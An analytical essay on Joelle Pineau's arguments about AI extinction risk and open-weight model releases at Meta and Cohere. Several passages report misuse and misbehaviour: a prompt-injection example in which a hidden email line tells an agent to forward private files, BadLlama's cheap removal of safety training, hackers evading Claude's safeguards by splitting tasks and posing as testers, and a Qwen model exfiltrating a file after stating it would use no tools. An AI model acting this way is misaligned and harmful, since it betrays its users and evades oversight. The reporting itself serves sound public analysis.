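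The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured paid volunteers' immediate reactions to a few headlines, which may differ from the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money. Pineau was talking about bandwidth, and these experiments did not measure how lawmakers, funders or researchers allocate it.

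The evidence about lawmakers is thin and mixed. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House and Downing Street by late 2023, and the UK was then preparing an AI Safety Summit. But the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act the day after Meta's event in Paris. The draft addressed present concerns by banning predictive policing and real-time biometric surveillance, though most of the work on it must have come before the May statement. Bengio argues that talk of extinction sped up AI regulation in general and so did more to address present harms than any earlier campaign. His claim is also unproven, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI risk at the same time.

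Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as losing jobs. If so, extinction warnings are more likely to crowd out other concerns among officials and funders than among voters.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the best case for Pineau's side. Richards, like Pineau, works at McGill and Mila. The essay also objects to assigning extinction an infinite cost, comparing this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because hell would be infinitely bad. But it relies more on the limits of institutions. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves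 attention. Requiring researchers to answer questionnaires about existential risk, for example, might displace questions about whether their work is reproducible or their models are biased.

Richards and colleagues are also more moderate than Pineau was in Paris. They accept some research on extinction risk and object only to making it a global priority. They name developments that would make the danger more pressing, including fully automated supply chains and AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Pineau gave no threshold of this kind in Washington.

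One weakness of the essay is its claim that prioritising extinction may hamper work on known harms but not vice versa. If attention is limited, time spent preventing fraud cannot also go to preventing extinction. Richards and colleagues also suspect that most AI researchers would not want to stop all AI research or destroy data centres, and infer that these researchers do not really accept the wager. That is probably right, but it undermines the claim that people worried about extinction assume it would be infinitely bad.

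Bengio replies to the crowding-out argument by asking whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. The analogy works where one remedy addresses both problems, as cutting emissions does for the climate and as Bengio says audits, testing and oversight do for AI. It fails for open release, because Bengio would consider keeping the code and weights of the most powerful general systems private to prevent a catastrophe, while Pineau wants developers to publish them. The two concerns compete on this policy, regardless of what survey participants think.

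### The charge that rivals wanted to shape the law

According to Heikkilä, Pineau and LeCun both said that those warning of extinction had an ulterior motive of influencing the laws that govern technology. The supporting quotations are LeCun's. He said that OpenAI was ahead, so "the right thing to do is to slam the door behind you". Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reported from the same event that LeCun was referring to proposals for new agencies to license the training of very large models, which OpenAI and Microsoft supported. LeCun thought that the companies behind these proposals wanted to suppress competition from open models and poorer startups.

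This is partly plausible. Large companies can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than small ones, and a licence that forbade publishing weights would end Meta's approach. But the charge does not fit Hinton, an emeritus professor, or Bengio, who wants international organisations rather than any one company to develop the most powerful systems. Kahn mentions an old distinction between Baptists and bootleggers, which the investor Marc Andreessen had just applied to AI. Both groups supported bans on alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers for profit. Even if some companies support licensing for profit, that does not settle whether people who support it out of conviction are right.

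Meta also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was relying on open models to catch up with its rivals. Pineau told Heikkilä that a company that shares its technology can "drive the way in which technology will then be done". If self-interest is a reason to discount OpenAI's warnings, the same applies to Meta's reassurances.

### Where LeCun went further

LeCun agreed with Pineau about openness and the attention given to extinction. He made a version of her infinite-cost point in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, saying that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". But he also made technical claims, which Pineau did not endorse in her published remarks from Paris.

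In Paris, LeCun called the idea of a superintelligent AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that he nevertheless expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually. He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He thinks evolution gave that desire to social, hierarchical species such as humans, but not to orangutans. He also thought engineers could hard-wire an AI's objectives so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails.

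LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which took decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone, as engineers can from a plane crash. According to Kahn, LeCun answers that people are "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they have not tested thoroughly in isolation. He is predicting how companies will behave, although he had just accused one of them of putting its commercial position first.

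LeCun also predicted that developers would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years. Three and a half years later, this has not happened, so he was wrong about the timing. Pineau now oversees their development at Cohere, and 20VC's *Cohere's Chief AI Officer, Joelle Pineau* (2025) advertised an interview with her under the heading "Why Scaling Laws Will Continue". Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more data and computing power. LeCun may still be right that another method will replace large language models. The notes to Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Research Frontier*, an interview with Pineau, list memory and world models, which represent how an environment behaves, among the next frontiers.

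The forecast matters to the extinction debate because LeCun used it to reassure people. He agreed with critics that language models were unsafe and hard to control, and doubted that anyone could build guardrails that users could not easily bypass. But he said that the models were "also not the future". Developers have kept building on them, so this reason for dismissing the danger has failed, while his admission that they are unsafe still stands. This does not show that language models will cause extinction.

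Pineau's argument does not depend on the forecast, but she gave no estimate of how likely extinction is and no reason to think it unlikely, a gap LeCun at least tried to fill. If extinction is likely enough, it should take up most of the discussion.

Pineau does not appear to have publicly discussed extinction by name since then. She came closest in a May 2026 AFP interview, published by The Star as *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). She complained that some people had "made people scared of AI as opposed to really understanding the real risks". She counts disruption to jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure among those risks. When the interviewer asked whether Cohere might get more publicity by warning of doom as its rivals do, she joked that "maybe we'd get a lot more air time". She still argued that fear crowds out more useful work, but this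 time she did not mention an infinite cost.

The dispute resumed that September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, responded much as Pineau had in 2023, arguing that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. This objection about misplaced attention does not address Christiano's claim about how likely and how close the danger is.

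## Openness at Cohere and Meta's turn to closed models

Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's fullest case for openness, the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in July 2024, nine months before Pineau announced she was leaving the company. He argued that developers want models they can adapt and run themselves, without depending on one supplier. Meta wanted similar independence after years of building phone apps under Apple's rules. It did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue.

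Zuckerberg also argued, like Pineau, that outside scrutiny would reduce accidental harm. He expected large institutions to counter deliberate misuse because they could run the same models on far more computers than a small group of criminals could. This is plausible for spam, which a big platform can filter, but less convincing for a biological weapon, where attacking may be much easier than defending.

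His support was conditional even then. City AM's *Meta’s Llama* quotes a 2024 podcast in which he said that if giving AI away became irresponsible, "then we won't". In February 2025 Meta turned this into written rules, its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. If a model would help an attacker significantly without being enough on its own, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. It would release models below both thresholds with suitable precautions.

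This limit is much clearer than Pineau's "non-zero risk" of 2022. But Meta judged its own models, and the word "uniquely" meant that a model could drop below the top threshold just because a rival had released something similar.

In July 2025, when Meta had begun to pursue "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). The following April, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory (*Introducing Muse Spark*), but did not release the model's weights.

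### Meta's partial return

Meta stayed closed for a fairly short time. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. This was its first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them.

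Zuckerberg published another essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. In it he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. The timing was awkward because a Meta model had hacked another company only days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

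Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Three years earlier, Meta's licence for Llama 2 had banned using it to improve a rival language model.

On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a version of its flagship. Meta says the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two linked desktop computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Its licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its annual revenue passes $20 million, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure (Riley, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding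 and agent work*, 2026). The revenue condition protects Meta's business. The ban on certain uses may restrain a law-abiding company, but not someone who already intends to break the law.

Meta gave the model extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds in the company's rules, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results in a document released with the weights and promised the full evaluation report later. Outsiders could therefore check the full evidence only after the release had become irreversible. The delay would matter less for a service that Meta could switch off.

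Zuckerberg had promised some outside control in August. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. That should be better than leaving both jobs to the team that wants to ship the model, if the board is willing to delay a launch.

### Why Pineau and LeCun left

Pineau announced in April 2025 that she was leaving Meta and left at the end of May, before Zuckerberg's note of caution and almost a year before Muse Spark. In University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, an interview given before she joined Cohere, she said that after eight years she had taken her work at Meta as far as she could. She also said that the political climate in the United States had shifted and that she wanted to focus on Canada's "digital sovereignty", by which she mainly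 meant technological independence from other countries.

Pineau described open access to models like LLaMA as her "passion project" and said she had defended open research inside Meta while other large companies were closing their models. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of that year to start a company that would continue his research on systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan.

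In Paris in 2023, Pineau objected to the attention given to extinction from AI without saying why it was unlikely. In the University Affairs interview, she said that there was "no realistic mechanism" to make AI domination of humanity the most likely trajectory. She argued that such scenarios assume continued exponential growth, which is rare in the physical world, and that AI may run short of energy.

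This argument addresses likelihood, which the debate needed, but it does not show that the risk is small. Most people would work hard to prevent a bad outcome with a 10 percent chance, even though it is not the most likely one. Growth would also be dangerous if it lasted just long enough for AI systems to become capable of escaping human control, and Pineau did not estimate whether energy would run short before then.

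She also said her team had withheld a text-to-speech model, apparently Voicebox, that could copy a voice from a single sample, because the potential for misuse was "unacceptably high". At the time, nobody had a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies synthetic audio) that could authenticate such voices. So Pineau accepts that some models should stay closed. Her test seems to be whether the likely misuse is serious and whether anyone can reliably reduce it.

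That test is sensible, but a watermark is a weaker safeguard for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone with the weights can try to remove it.

### What Cohere releases

Pineau told Pioneers of AI in early 2026 that Cohere's openness was one of the things that attracted her. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, also shared her impatience with talk of extinction. He said in May 2023 that imagining a model launching nuclear weapons was "not a productive discourse" and harmed practical policy work (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

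At that stage, however, Cohere let people download its earlier Command R and Command R+ models but required a paid licence for commercial use, VentureBeat reported. On 20 May 2026, nine months after Pineau's appointment, Cohere (2026) released Command A+, a language model with 218 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, which permits free commercial use. VentureBeat credits Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst with championing the decision. Cohere has since released smaller models, including *North Mini Code*, for programming, and an Arabic transcription model whose changelog entry lists the same licence.

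| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Command R and R+ | 2024 | Weights, for noncommercial use |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Cohere's Command A+ | May 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Weights, with limits on large hosting companies and on some uses |

Cohere's terms for its flagship model are now more generous than Meta's. Cohere markets Command A+ for critical infrastructure, a use that Meta's licence forbids.

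Cohere calls Command A+ "open source", but by Pineau's definition it is only open-weight, because Cohere announced the weights without the training data or training code. The Apache licence covers how people may use the released files, but does not require Cohere to release the data or code.

Cohere also sells North, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as searching files or sending email. Pineau compared Cohere's models to an engine and North to the vehicle. A company that earns money from its platform can afford to give away some of its models, and a free model may bring it customers.

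In July 2026 Cohere signed an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive in support of open-weight models. Meta, OpenAI and Google also signed, and Anthropic was the main exception, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026). OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, so signing the letter is weak evidence of how a company handles its own best work.

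### OpenClaw and "early and often"

Pineau gave her fullest recent argument for openness on Pioneers of AI, just after an agent program called OpenClaw became popular. People downloaded it to their own computers and connected it to their email, calendars and other accounts. Pineau had heard that users had created about 150,000 agents, each with its own data and skills.

Pineau worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. For example, an attacker might email a user a message with a hidden line telling the agent to forward private files. The agent has to read the message to do its job, and it may follow the hidden line.

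She expected OpenClaw to expose many such weaknesses, and thought that the sooner people learned about them, the sooner they could build defences. In her view, a developer can do "all the red teaming you want in house" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and still miss what people will do with it at scale. She therefore favoured "open sourcing early and often".

She was even more interested in how the agents affected each other. Developers usually test an agent alone in a static environment, but OpenClaw's agents exchanged information, negotiated and tried to pass on their work. Pineau compared them to self-driving taxis stuck in a parking lot, each blocked by the others' movements. This can happen even when every taxi works properly, so testing them one at a time would not reveal it. She hoped to learn what social norms networks of agents need.

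This is the best part of her case, because a single laboratory would struggle to create 150,000 agents with different owners and purposes. But she called the network a "sandbox", which normally means a closed environment where mistakes do no damage, even though these agents had access to real people's accounts.

Pineau also said that consumers are largely responsible for their own privacy, while Cohere's business customers expect strong protection and the company "can't afford to take some shortcuts". So the consumers who try an agent early suffer much of the harm that reveals its faults, and the businesses that adopt one later benefit. That may be fair to volunteers who understand the risk, but it is not fair to the people whose messages are in their inboxes.

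### Patches and copies

Pineau's premise is that wide use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. This is probably true, but it is an argument for deploying models widely, which does not require openness. A company that runs a closed chatbot for millions of people also discovers unexpected uses, and it can often see them more clearly because the conversations pass through its own servers. Meta, by contrast, could not keep up with most of what people built on Llama 2. Openness does let outsiders investigate too, and publish faults that a company might prefer to keep quiet.

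OpenClaw is also an imperfect test of open weights. It is ordinary software that connects to a language model, which may be open or closed. When someone finds a security flaw in OpenClaw, its developers can publish a corrected version.

People are more likely to install a correction when the flaw harms them. Prompt injection harms the person running the agent, who therefore has good reason to update it, but a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing scams has no reason to switch to a version that refuses. Early release therefore works much better for finding weaknesses that hurt users than for stopping users who want to hurt others, though Pineau applied it to both problems.

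Suppose one kind of misuse does 10 units of harm a week. A closed provider that takes 20 weeks to notice and block it allows 200 units. If open release lets someone notice it after 5 weeks, but abusers keep using the old weights for two years, the total is 1,040 units. Open release then does less harm overall only if the earlier warning prevents more than 840 units elsewhere, for instance by improving later models, or if the abusers would have used another open model anyway.

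That last possibility is serious. Riley reported that three Chinese open models beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test, so criminals who wanted help with programming already had better options. In such cases, another release may add little harm. But any developer can use this excuse, even one whose model becomes the best available.

Safety training does not solve the problem, because people with the weights can train a model further and undo it. In 2023 Jeffrey Ladish, who had warned of phishing after the LLaMA leak, and three colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The model kept its general abilities, as they reported in *BadLlama*. Meta's extra training for Muse Spark Open should stop casual misuse but is unlikely to stop a determined expert.

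The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar view of the trade-off. It credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that developers cannot recall these models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

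In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. They got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan could reasonably say that nobody had documented a case of the predicted wave of misuse. There is now at least one documented case of serious misuse, though it doesn't show that the predicted wave has arrived.

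The campaign is mixed evidence for closing models, however. Claude's weights are private, but the hackers were still able to use it. Anthropic could ban their accounts once it noticed them, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded model. According to Anthropic, the hackers relied mainly on common open-source security tools, so ordinary defences still matter. But many organisations are poorly defended, and cheaper attacks will reach more of them.

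Open models can also help defenders. After an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself because closed models had failed to help. A safeguard that blocks an attacker's request can also block a defender's, since both may need to study the same weakness.

The evidence supports early release only for models weak enough that their worst likely mistakes are small and reversible. Pineau's decision about the voice model suggests she would agree, but on Pioneers of AI she didn't say at what point releasing "early and often" should stop.

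### Control over national AI systems

Pineau's case for openness is stronger when the concern is dependence on a foreign supplier. She told Pioneers of AI that sovereignty essentially means having some control over one's technology, and that much of the demand for it comes from wanting reliable access. She told University Affairs that Canadian researchers must choose between a limited number of federal supercomputers and expensive cloud services hosted abroad. She also wanted a national strategy for sharing data while protecting privacy.

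An example of her point came soon afterward, in June 2026, when, as McLauchlan noted, the US government temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. A Canadian hospital relying on one of those models would have suddenly lost access, but one running Command A+ on its own servers could have kept using it. Nobody can take back released weights, which protects the hospital but also makes misuse hard to stop. The hospital would still need imported chips and depend on Cohere or another developer for a better model later.

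Having a model's weights does not make the model trustworthy either, as Cohere has pointed out. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, describes a test of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models in a closed environment. The model tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage site in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one test cannot establish why the model did this. But the warning is sound, because a customer who runs a model on its own servers still has to restrict what the model can access.

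It also undercuts Cohere's marketing. In May, Cohere said that Command A+ offers "zero hidden backdoors" and full visibility into its behaviour because its weights are open. Customers can test those weights, as Cohere tested Qwen's, but they cannot tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers. The training data and code would give them more to check, but Cohere has not announced the release of either.
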